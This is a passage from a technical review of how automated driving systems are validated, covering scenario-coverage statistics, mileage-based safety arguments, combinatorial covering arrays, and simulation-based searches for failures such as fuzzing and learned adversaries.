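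The recordings must also cover the places where the scenario types occur. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types specific to mountains. The highD recordings come from six sites on German motorways, where drivers must keep to the right when they can. Hauer and colleagues contrast this rule with practice in the United States. The model also assumes that traffic stays the same. Recordings made before rental e-scooters arrived in a city cannot show how people ride them there.

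Someone must also choose p, which Hauer and colleagues concede is difficult to do in advance. A sensible value depends on how many vehicles will run the software and how severe the event could be. At five scenarios per kilometre, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day encounters a 1-in-100,000 scenario type about 50 times a day.

The number of scenarios needed also depends on what the developer treats as a separate type. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to define the types. The network compresses three seconds of movement by up to nine vehicles in the highD dataset into a short code, then assigns the scene to the most similar entry in a catalogue it learned during training. The researchers produced catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 types and applied Hauer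 and colleagues' model to each. For p = 0.001 at 95% confidence, the number of scenarios needed rose from 3,853 with 64 types to 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a finer catalogue contains rarer types, which take longer to reappear, as in the city example. The training set held 9,841 scenes, so a type with a single member has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. For such a type the formula gives about 29,500 scenarios, close to the figure for 128 types. When the researchers set p to 0.00001, the hypothetical type was again the rarest, and all three catalogues needed roughly 300,000 scenarios.

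The experiment's results depended heavily on the choice of catalogue, and the researchers found no reliable metric for making that choice. Finer catalogues reproduced the scenes more accurately but were no better at predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes. The researchers had balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes without a lane change, so the probabilities in the catalogues are not those of real traffic.

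A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scene to its nearest type, however poor the match, so a new type would be labeled as an existing one. One of Hauer and colleagues' city examples has the same weakness because it uses data that other researchers had sorted by hand into six predefined types, so it could not reveal a seventh.

### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

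Hauer and colleagues' model tests for one missing type at a time, and the user has to supply that type's probability. An older method, Good–Turing estimation, estimates the combined probability of all missing types from the data alone. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of scenarios sampled. Types seen only once could easily have been missed, so their number helps indicate how likely the unseen types are as a group. If 12 types appear once among 50,000 scenarios, the chance that the next scenario belongs to an unseen type is about 12 in 50,000, or 0.024%.

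*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case expected squared error of this estimate is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for n samples. With 50,000 scenarios, that means a typical error of about 0.35 percentage points, far larger than the estimate itself. However, the bound covers every possible distribution, and the error is much smaller when nearly all scenarios belong to common types.

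Chao's lower bound, a related formula from 1984, estimates the minimum number of missing types. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With 12 types seen once and eight seen twice, the estimate is 144 ÷ 16 = 9 missing types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this work to situations with too few examples by estimating the total probability of all states seen fewer than a set number of times. That suits scenario libraries, because one example of a cut-in in fog is hardly better than none. All these estimates depend on independent samples and a sound list of types, and they do not show which types are missing or how dangerous those types are.

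### Two rare conditions at once

Finding a compound event can take far more data than finding any one of its conditions alone. As an invented example, suppose the traffic lights at a junction are dark in one scenario in 10,000, and the ego vehicle has lost its mobile data connection in one in 100,000. A developer needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing the first condition and 300,000 for the second. If the two are independent, they coincide in one scenario in a billion (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹), so the developer needs about 3 billion scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing both together. At five scenarios per kilometre, that is about 600 million km of driving.

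But a power cut can cause both conditions by switching off the traffic lights and the mobile phone masts. The answer then depends on how often the lights are dark when the connection fails.

| Share of lost connections that coincide with dark lights | Probability of both together | Scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
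| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If power cuts cause half of all lost connections, the two occur together 5,000 times more often than if they were independent. A developer who multiplied their probabilities and so left the combination out of the library would have omitted an event that a fleet driving a million kilometres a day meets about 25 times a day on average.

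Even the last column is misleading, because power cuts also violate the assumption that samples are independent. The combination may not occur for years and then occur thousands of times in one afternoon. The developer therefore needs to count power cuts. If a city has a large one every five years on average, a developer would have to record there for 15 years to have a 95% chance of capturing one, however many cars it uses. Recording in 15 such cities with separate grids would take one year.

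### Proving safety by distance driven

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles instead of scenarios. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate as p, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock also calculated distances for more demanding questions and for less severe outcomes.

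| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so an equally safe car would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. Hauer and colleagues cite Wachenfeld and Winner's calculation that a test on German motorways would need about 6.6 billion km. That is ten times the average distance between fatal crashes there, so safer roads require longer tests. A test of that length has an even chance of showing that a car twice as safe as human drivers is no worse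 than they are.

When Kalra and Paddock published their estimates, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the total has grown since. That is more than enough to meet the no-failure minimums for injuries and crashes, but a small fraction of the billions of miles needed to measure a death rate.

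In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Les, another contributor, quotes a reply to this objection, which says that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can demonstrate before mass operation is permitted, when only a small test fleet exists. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) still maintain in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that road testing alone cannot provide the evidence at a practical scale.

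Software updates complicate the count for fleets of any size, because the formula treats every mile as a test of the same car. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day and receive new software every week would cover 4.2 million miles per version. That is just enough to reach the minimum for injuries, but only about a sixty-fifth of the distance needed for deaths.

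Starting from zero after every update is probably too strict, since a new version may behave like the old one in most situations. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, prefers to ask how much safe driving should add to the confidence engineers already had. He and Bev Littlewood made this argument about airliners in 1993. The target was an accident probability of one in a billion per hour, and the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the case that airliners met it. Strigini accepts that cars and their surroundings change, but defends the calculation as a best case, because a safety claim that lacks support even when nothing changes is too optimistic.

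Scenario data remain useful after a software update more than mileage does. How often a horse runs along a motorway does not depend on the software version, so a developer can combine recordings from every version and from human drivers. This is an advantage of scenario libraries, although a new version that leaves larger gaps may lead to more cut-ins and so change the mix of scenarios it encounters.

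### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes it harder to train an ADS. Neural networks learn in small steps, and at each step a program estimates from a batch of data which change would improve the network. If only safety-critical moments carry information about that change, all the other moments add noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that when a critical moment has probability 10⁻ʳ, an estimate from all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one that ignores the uninformative moments. If one moment in a million is critical, averaging over all the data therefore requires at least a million times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in r. In terms of the probability p of a critical moment, it is the same 1/p growth as in the coupon collector's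 formula.

Crash records alone would not be enough. An earlier version of the paper by Liu and Feng (2022) explains that the network also needs data on near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash. As vehicles become safer, they also produce fewer critical events to learn from. Common techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but ratios in driving data often exceed a million to 1. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests filling each training batch with equal numbers of failures and successes to handle the same imbalance when training a model to predict failures.

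Liu and Feng propose three remedies that developers can combine: making better use of data on rare events, building systems that generalise and reason better, and preventing critical situations, for example through defensive driving or roadside sensors. Scenario-based testing also concentrates effort on rare events, but Liu and Feng note that many existing methods can handle only short scenes with few moving road users. These methods therefore leave out many compound events and most multi-vehicle failures.

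### The heavy-tail argument

Liu and Feng hold that the shape of the distribution of critical events is not essential, because rarity itself is the problem. Koopman considers the shape decisive. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of event types that are each too rare to expect in the data but together pose too great a risk to ignore.

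In two hypothetical worlds, one scenario in 10,000 is a surprise. The first world has ten types of surprise, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The second has 100,000 types, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. In either world, a developer who records a million scenarios meets about 100 surprises. If the developer teaches the system to handle every type recorded, the system will almost certainly handle all ten types in the first world. In the second, it will handle about 100 of the 100,000 types, and the rate of surprises will fall by 0.1%.

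Each position is right about a different task. Measuring how often surprises occur depends only on their total frequency, which is the same in both worlds. Eliminating surprises by adding them to a library one at a time depends heavily on how that frequency is distributed across types. A developer can use Good–Turing estimation to tell which world it is in. In the first world, each surprise type in the data has appeared about ten times, so the estimated probability of encountering a new type is close to zero. In the second, nearly every type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is still about 1 in 10,000.

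There is some evidence that human and automated driving behaviour is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremes are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a power law with one or two parameters describes the variability of both kinds of driving, especially at the extremes. This supports only part of Koopman's argument, because it concerns how far drivers depart from typical behaviour, not how many types of event exist. Developers of scenario libraries could also use such a law to generate severe versions of a known scenario at realistic rates.

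Many of the events that worry Koopman are unusual combinations of ordinary things. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on in the first, and wait until the worker turns the sign in the second. Koopman considers the number of such cases infinite for practical purposes, and retraining a system on a known case does not always fix it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this argument to the search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448. If the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards supports deployment.

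Koopman stresses that developers don't need to find every rare event, only enough of them that the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks robotaxis could easily take another decade to reach that point, if they can reach it at all. An unfamiliar event also doesn't always lead to a failure. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and they see promise in vision-language models, despite those models' tendency to invent things. Counting scenario types cannot measure how well a system handles types it has never seen. In the second imaginary world, a system that coped with 99% of surprises at first sight would reduce the failure rate to one scenario in a million without any additions to its library.

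For now, the industry relies on remote assistance, in which human staff advise vehicles from a distance. Koopman thinks robotaxis in general use need it. But it works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Staffing is also a problem because many vehicles can need help at once, for example during a power cut.

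## What combinatorial test sets guarantee about compound events

Recordings of real driving contain a combination of two rare conditions, such as failed traffic lights and a lost data connection, only after the two have occurred together in traffic. A program that generates tests can combine them before that happens, provided that both are on the tester's list of conditions.

In combinatorial testing, a program assembles a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. Testers call this property t-way coverage and the set a covering array of strength t, or a pairwise set if t is 2. If a failure occurs whenever t parameters take certain values, whatever the others are, at least one test in the set will trigger it, however rarely that combination occurs on the road.

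### Building a covering array

The tester chooses the parameters, divides each into a few values and rules out impossible combinations, and a program then assembles the tests. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) explains the steps with three parameters: the weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), the road (straight or a T-junction) and the ego vehicle's action (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn). These form 18 combinations, and a rule against left turns on a straight road leaves 15.

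The rule also leaves 20 pairs of values. Six combine weather and road, nine combine weather and action, and five combine road and action. Each test covers three pairs, one of each kind. After a first test with sun, a straight road and driving straight on, the program searches for the test that covers the most new pairs, such as a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain. Nine tests can cover all 20 pairs. No smaller set can, because each test covers only one of the nine pairs of weather and action. Each cell in the table below represents one test and shows its road.

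| | Drive straight on | Turn left | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunny** | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| **Rainy** | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| **Cloudy** | T-junction | T-junction | Straight road |

The set covers every pair of conditions among rain, a U-turn, and a straight road, but no test combines all three.

The rules that exclude combinations need as much care as the parameters. *Incomplete MaxSAT approaches for combinatorial testing* gives an illustrative driving example with two light conditions, three environments, two types of motor and three sensors. Three rules cut the 36 combinations to 19, and one of them wrongly confines electric cars to towns. In a real test set, a similar error would remove valid tests without lowering the coverage score, because the score counts only combinations that the rules allow.

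### Twenty parameters with five values each

Suppose a developer describes a cut-in with 20 parameters of five values each. There are 5²⁰ possible combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. The 20 parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 value pairs. Each test covers 190 of them, and about 50 tests can cover them all.

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) built a slightly smaller test set for a street where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Their 16 parameters included the cars' colours and models, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and fog. Testing every combination would have taken 31 billion tests, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of parameter values.

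Pairwise coverage guarantees much less about larger combinations. Any three of the 20 parameters can take 5³ = 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests can contain at most 50 of them, or 40%. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Strength t | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests | Largest share that 50 tests can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 100% |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 40% |
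| 4 | 3.0 million | 625 | 8% |
| 6 | 606 million | 15,625 | 0.3% |

If the tunnel exit, low sun, wet road and van in the earlier example are values of four different parameters, 50 pairwise tests have at most an 8% chance of including all four in the same test. A four-way set is certain to include them. The chance that 50 pairwise tests include a given combination of six values is roughly 0.3%.

Six-way coverage takes many tests but is feasible. It probably requires more than the minimum of 15,625, because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. A set of 316,000 tests drawn at random would miss fewer than one of the 606 million combinations on average, so at least one set of that size must cover them all. At one minute per simulation, 1,000 computers could run such a set in a little over five hours. Running all 9.5 × 10¹³ possible tests would take them about 180,000 years.

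### The evidence that few factors are enough

The case for combinatorial testing is based on past software failures. NIST, the US standards laboratory, states on its web page *Autonomous Systems* (updated June 2026) that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. It concludes that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can give high assurance. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

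NIST also gives a driving example, attributing a well-known fatal Tesla crash to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A four-way test set would have included this combination if the truck's height and angle had been on the list of parameters, but the need for those parameters is easier to see after a crash than before.

Engineers learned the six-factor rule from conventional software, where it plausibly holds because programmers write decisions that depend on a few conditions at a time. A neural network computes its output from thousands of pixels together, so nothing in its construction limits a failure to six factors, though some failures could still depend on very few. For example, a network whose training images included no white vans in fog might miss such a van whatever the rest of the scene looked like. Tuncali and colleagues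 suspect that gaps in the training data or the structure of the network make object detectors sensitive to particular combinations of this kind.

NIST sees neural networks as a further reason to use combinatorial methods. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so code coverage reveals little about it, and input coverage may be the only way to judge whether testing was adequate. NIST also offers a program that measures the t-way coverage of an existing test set and lists the missing combinations. A developer could apply it to a library drawn from recordings without generating a new library.

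Direct evidence on driving comes mainly from automatic emergency braking, a much simpler function than an ADS. Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing*, examined crashes that a search program had found in two braking systems. They found that at least four parameters had to interact to make a critical scenario highly probable. Four is within NIST's figure of six, but pairwise testing guarantees coverage only of combinations of two.

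### Pairwise, three-way and random tests compared

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototype braking systems in an industrial simulator. They took their parameters from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, and allowed up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They distinguished five types of crash: one in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, and four in which its front or side hit the first or second pedestrian.

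| Test set | Tests | System 1: crashes | System 1: types found | System 2: crashes | System 2: types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 4 of 5 | 77 | 5 of 5 |
| Random (ten sets) | 978 each | 39 on average | 2 to 4 | 34 on average | 3 or 4 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 of 5 | 1,898 | 5 of 5 |

On the first system, the pairwise set caused no more crashes than a random set of the same size, but it found at least as many types of crash as any of the ten random sets. It missed one type, a crash into the vehicle ahead, which only two of the 21,418 three-way tests produced. Klück and colleagues emphasise that the three-way set found every type on both systems, but it was more than twice as large as all ten random sets combined. On the first system, those ten sets together also found all five types.

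The larger number of three-way tests does not explain the result on the second system. None of the 9,780 random tests ended with the front of the car hitting the second pedestrian, while 286 of the three-way tests did. At the three-way tests' crash rate, the random tests would have produced about 130 such crashes. The two generators must have produced different mixes of scenarios, and the random one probably made too few in which the second pedestrian mattered.

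The researchers also found that the pairwise set happened to contain 42% of the three-way combinations, 13% of the four-way ones and 4% of the five-way ones. The random sets averaged 34%, 11% and 3%, so the pairwise set's advantage almost disappeared for the combinations it did not guarantee. Klück and colleagues say that the highest combination strength needed to test automated driving is still unknown.

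### A trial with planted faults

A tester who plants known faults can count how many of them a set of tests finds. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, did this with a simulated car that had to find a target in a road network while avoiding parked and moving cars. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. Each distance had six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 possible combinations, so testing at least one map for every combination would amount to complete three-way coverage.

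The program generated 20,000 maps and simulated only those that filled an empty cell. These maps, about 170 in all, reached 80% coverage. In the same computing time, a random generator ran 218 maps and reached 36%. The car drove each map seven times, with a different planted fault each time, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times.

On average, a map from the coverage-driven set revealed 5.05 of the seven faults and a random map revealed 4.50, although the coverage-driven set had more than twice the coverage. Each method found all seven faults across all its maps. In further runs at different levels of coverage, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found faults.

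Even the small advantage may come mostly from longer routes rather than variety. It was largest for two faults that affected only overtaking, and the coverage-driven maps revealed these faults in 16% more of the runs. These maps had longer routes because some cells required a distant target, and a longer route gives the car more chances to overtake.

The trial was also a weak test of the idea. The researchers chose seven faults that were easy to detect, because the car had an accident in about a third of its runs even without a planted fault. Random testing was therefore very likely to do well. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software and with faults that need several conditions or a particular sequence of events. Faults of this second kind are the ones that matter for compound events, but none of the seven was chosen to represent them.

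NIST lists a more favourable 2022 result by Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues. They made small deliberate changes to a driver assistance system and found that selecting scenarios by the combinations they covered considerably reduced the testing effort without reducing the share of changes detected.

### ComOpT and the Apollo driving software

Li and colleagues applied their tool to version 6.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They tested only planning and control, so the simulator supplied the positions of objects in place of perception. The tool generated the first 15 abstract scenarios of a pairwise set on a map of part of San Francisco and made three concrete scenarios from each.

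Of these 45 tests, 39 exposed a problem, such as harsh braking, running a red light or failing to make a simple right turn because Apollo had not changed lanes first. Five were safety-critical, meaning they involved a collision or a dangerously close approach. The tool then varied the tests by adding a vehicle timed to reach a point on Apollo's path just before Apollo did. Of 273 varied scenarios, 243 exposed a problem and 130 were safety-critical.

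ComOpT won first place among more than 110 teams in a 2021 testing competition, and it found many faults with only 15 abstract scenarios. But software that fails 39 of 45 tests would probably fail many random tests too, and Li and colleagues did not run any for comparison.

In the varied scenarios, the safety-critical share rose from 11% to 48%, but the coverage score did not change because the added vehicles stayed within the limits of the original abstract scenario. Such a scenario might allow three to six vehicles, for example. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, since the tool aimed to produce them, but the increase shows how much can vary within one covered combination.

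### Comparisons since 2025

*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing 482 tests for a motorway cut-in. A grid of relative speed, distance and duration gave 11,776 concrete scenarios. Each test counted as covering its neighbours on the grid, and the neighbourhood was smaller for common or dangerous scenarios. The paper also measured how accurately each set of tests located the boundary between collision and no collision.

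| Method | Coverage | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' method | 100% | 8% |
| Combinatorial | 86.5% | 14% |
| Random | 84.3% | 19% |
| Importance sampling (favours likely, dangerous cases) | 72.0% | 7% |

The comparison favours the researchers' own method, which they designed to maximise this kind of coverage. It is also unclear what the combinatorial set covered. The grid has 46 distance values and 16 speed values, so a full pairwise set needs at least 46 × 16 = 736 tests. The combinatorial set had 482, so it must have used coarser values or left out pairs. The more useful result is that importance sampling had the lowest coverage but the smallest boundary error. Concentrating tests near the boundary helped more in finding where a system starts to fail than spreading them evenly.

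Cui and colleagues still count pairs, such as a behaviour and the failure that followed, in their scheme for generated simulations. But Mühlenstädt and Bause report a criticism, made in an earlier framework, that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

### Several vehicles and several stages

Covering arrays suit features that stay fixed during a test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how programs use these arrays to combine road layouts and other static features, but calls it infeasible to explore every way a scene can develop.

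Suppose five vehicles surround the ego vehicle and each performs one of four manoeuvres in each of three stages. These 15 choices allow 4¹⁵, or about 1.1 billion, possible sequences. A fourth stage multiplies the number by 1,024. If the tester treats each of the 15 choices as a parameter, six-way coverage requires at least 4⁶, or 4,096, tests. But a chain of events that depends on what all five vehicles do in two successive stages involves ten choices. To guarantee that every such chain appears, the tester needs at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, tests.

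Stages also represent time only roughly. Their order can show whether a cut-in happens before or after the sun blinds the cameras, but specifying a gap of half a second or two seconds requires a further parameter. Li and colleagues avoid long sequences by treating any route as a chain of short journeys, each with one junction or one stretch of road. This keeps the test set small but excludes failures that build up from one junction to the next.

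A more basic difficulty is that a tester can prescribe all 15 manoeuvres only for scripted actors. If the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, most of what they do in the second and third stages depends on how the run unfolds, so the tester cannot set it in advance. In the earlier example of ten braking cars, the van's cut-in is the only manoeuvre the tester needs to prescribe. One test with ten responsive cars could expose the failure, which more combinations of scripted manoeuvres would miss.

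### How many tests are required and how many are feasible

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to set a target without knowing the right strength. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converts the distance that a statistical proof of safety would require into a number of scenarios, then estimates how many scenarios a developer could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one.

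A factor of ten is a small gap in this field, and cheaper computing could close it. Unlike a choice of t, the target also has the advantage of being linked to an accepted level of risk. However, a number of scenarios can replace a distance only if they represent what a vehicle would meet over that distance. The paper lists representative scenario catalogues and adequate sensor simulation among the unsolved problems.

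In a doctoral thesis at the same university, *Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach (2020) divides the driving function into layers and tests each one only with the parameters that affect it. The position of the sun, for example, affects perception but does not directly affect braking. This approach reduced the number of tests by up to two orders of magnitude. The risk is that testing layers separately misses some compound events that cause trouble across layers. Glare that delays detection by half a second may be harmless unless a van also cuts in closely. Both the total number of tests and the size of the reduction depended strongly on the required coverage and on how finely the tester divided the parameters. Amersbach left the question of how to choose the coverage and the parameter divisions to future research.

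### Three gaps and what more computing can do

With more computing, developers can cover combinations of more than t values by moving from pairwise to three-way coverage and beyond, in principle up to the full set. The number of tests rises steeply, however. For the emergency braking systems, going from pairwise to three-way coverage multiplied it by 22, and two more increases by the same factor would bring it to about 10 million. Developers can run some of these larger test sets, but they don't know how large the combinations they need to cover are.

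Combinatorial tests can also miss failures that occur between the values chosen for a continuous parameter. Tuncali and colleagues ran 47 tests using four values each for the starting positions and the pedestrian's speed. In one test, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered around it. When a search program varied the positions and speed freely, keeping all the colours and models the same, it found a case in which the ego vehicle hit the white car.

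More computing power can narrow this gap but not close it. Doubling the number of values per parameter multiplies the minimum number of tests for six-way coverage by 64. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) combines covering arrays with low-dispersion sequences, which spread test points so that no large region stays empty. Even then, results carry over to the untested points in between only if the system behaves similarly at neighbouring points, which a neural network may not do.

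More computing cannot make up for a parameter missing from the list. Complete six-way coverage of 20 parameters gives no information about a 21st, because the simulator normally holds it at the same default value in every test. If dirt on the camera lens is not listed, all 316,000 tests run with a clean lens. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that completely defines an ODD, and therefore none that would guarantee a complete list. Recorded driving and incident reports can reveal a missing parameter, because lenses get dirty on real roads whether or not dirt is listed, but only as slowly as the events occur.

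## Simulation experiments that search for failures outside a fixed set

A developer who tests against a covering array or a set of recordings chooses every test before the first run, so the results never affect which tests follow. In the lane-change example from Hauer and colleagues, the newer software version passed a recorded test only because it never attempted the manoeuvre. To test its lane change, a tester needs a gap barely large enough for this version to accept, and can find one only by running the software.

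Hauer and colleagues therefore advise developers to derive new tests for each version from a hypothesis about where it will fail, for example at the extremes of a parameter's range. They add that without such a hypothesis, nobody can show in general that testing block by block reveals more faults than choosing tests at random. Search methods apply this advice in a loop, in which a program runs a test, measures how close the ego vehicle came to failure, and uses the result to choose the next test.

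### Fuzzing guided by a danger score

Fuzzing comes from software security, where a program keeps altering an input until the software under test fails. In driving, the input is a scenario. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, a tool that starts from a map, a starting point and a destination. It adds vehicles, pedestrians, weather and invisible slippery patches, then lets the ADS drive the route in a simulator. A detector looks for collisions, traffic offences and a vehicle that gets stuck. If it finds none, the tool scores the driving, lowering the score for signs of recklessness such as hard acceleration, and steers the next round towards scenarios that produce worse driving.

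Evolutionary search does the same with a population of scenarios. It keeps the most dangerous ones, then combines and alters them. Suppose a cut-in at 14 m leaves the ego vehicle 6 m to spare. The program tries 12 m and 16 m, which leave 3 m and 8 m. It keeps the 12 m version and varies the other car's speed as well. After a few rounds it may reach a collision at 11.3 m and 13.1 m/s, which lies between the values a grid would test.

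DriveFuzz found 33 new faults, including 17 in Autoware, an open-source ADS, and 13 in a simpler driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. The tool tests the complete system because an error in one module may do harm only in another. For example, a small misjudgement of distance can look harmless in a perception test but still mislead the planner.

The remaining three faults were in CARLA itself. A search for bad outcomes will find weaknesses in the simulator as well as in the vehicle, so someone has to check which of the two caused each failure. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that a program rewarded only for bad outcomes may learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulator, or may keep producing one easy kind of crash instead of finding others.

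### Near misses in tests that the vehicle passed

Simulations are slow, so it matters where a search begins. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from tests the vehicle has already passed. Foresee searches the log of each test for moments when another road user's path crossed the ego vehicle's or nearly did. It ranks these moments by risk, extracts a clip of a few seconds on either side of the riskiest ones, and runs each clip four times with small changes. It may replace the nearest vehicle with a different model, which can be faster or longer, or give the nearest vehicle a random steering input.

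The experiment used two research driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 120 urban routes in CARLA. For each system, Naziri and Stocco excluded the routes on which it had already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. They then compared three ways of choosing the moments to alter: random choice, Foresee, and SelfOracle, an earlier tool that detects camera images unlike those it was trained on. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per route, each method had a budget of about 1,800 short simulations, or about 15 hours. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

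| Choice of moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

All of these collisions happened on routes that the system had passed. Passing a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass slightly different versions of it. The benefit of targeted search depends on the system. Foresee found nearly three times as many collisions as random choice on InterFuser, but only slightly more on Transfuser.

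Naziri and Stocco also measured how much their search missed. For InterFuser, they altered every route at every second, which took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. Foresee had found 40% as many. This larger search used only Foresee's two kinds of change, so 233 is the most collisions Foresee could have found, and InterFuser may have other failures.

Restarting a drive in the middle also assumes that a vehicle that can complete a manoeuvre can complete it from any point along the way, a property that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls determinacy. The paper tested eight open autopilots for determinacy and for rationality, which means that a vehicle that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Most lacked these properties. For such systems, a collision in a clip may not recur in the full drive, and a clip without a collision does not rule one out in the full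 drive.

### Adversaries that learn during the drive

DriveFuzz sets the other road users' behaviour before the run starts. One of its four kinds of actor obeys traffic rules and responds to traffic, while the others follow set manoeuvres, travel in a straight line regardless of obstacles, or stand still. A learned adversary instead adjusts its actions throughout the run to create difficulties for the ego vehicle.

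In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle on a three-lane motorway (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Ten times a second, each vehicle could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. That gives 33⁸, or 1.4 trillion, joint choices each time, far too many for a covering array. The network learned by reinforcement, trying actions and shifting towards those that earned a reward. The reward was 20 points if the ego vehicle crashed and zero otherwise.

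Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost every moment of driving was irrelevant to a crash. This is the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe. The remedy was to edit the data before training:

1. A program calculates for each moment whether a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second.
2. It deletes the moments when none could.
3. It joins the remaining moments together as if they had followed one another directly.
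4. The training program then assigns credit for a crash only to the decisions in these moments.

The editing removed 99.3% of all time steps, including every step of 80.5% of drives. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on the shortened data with the same learning algorithm.

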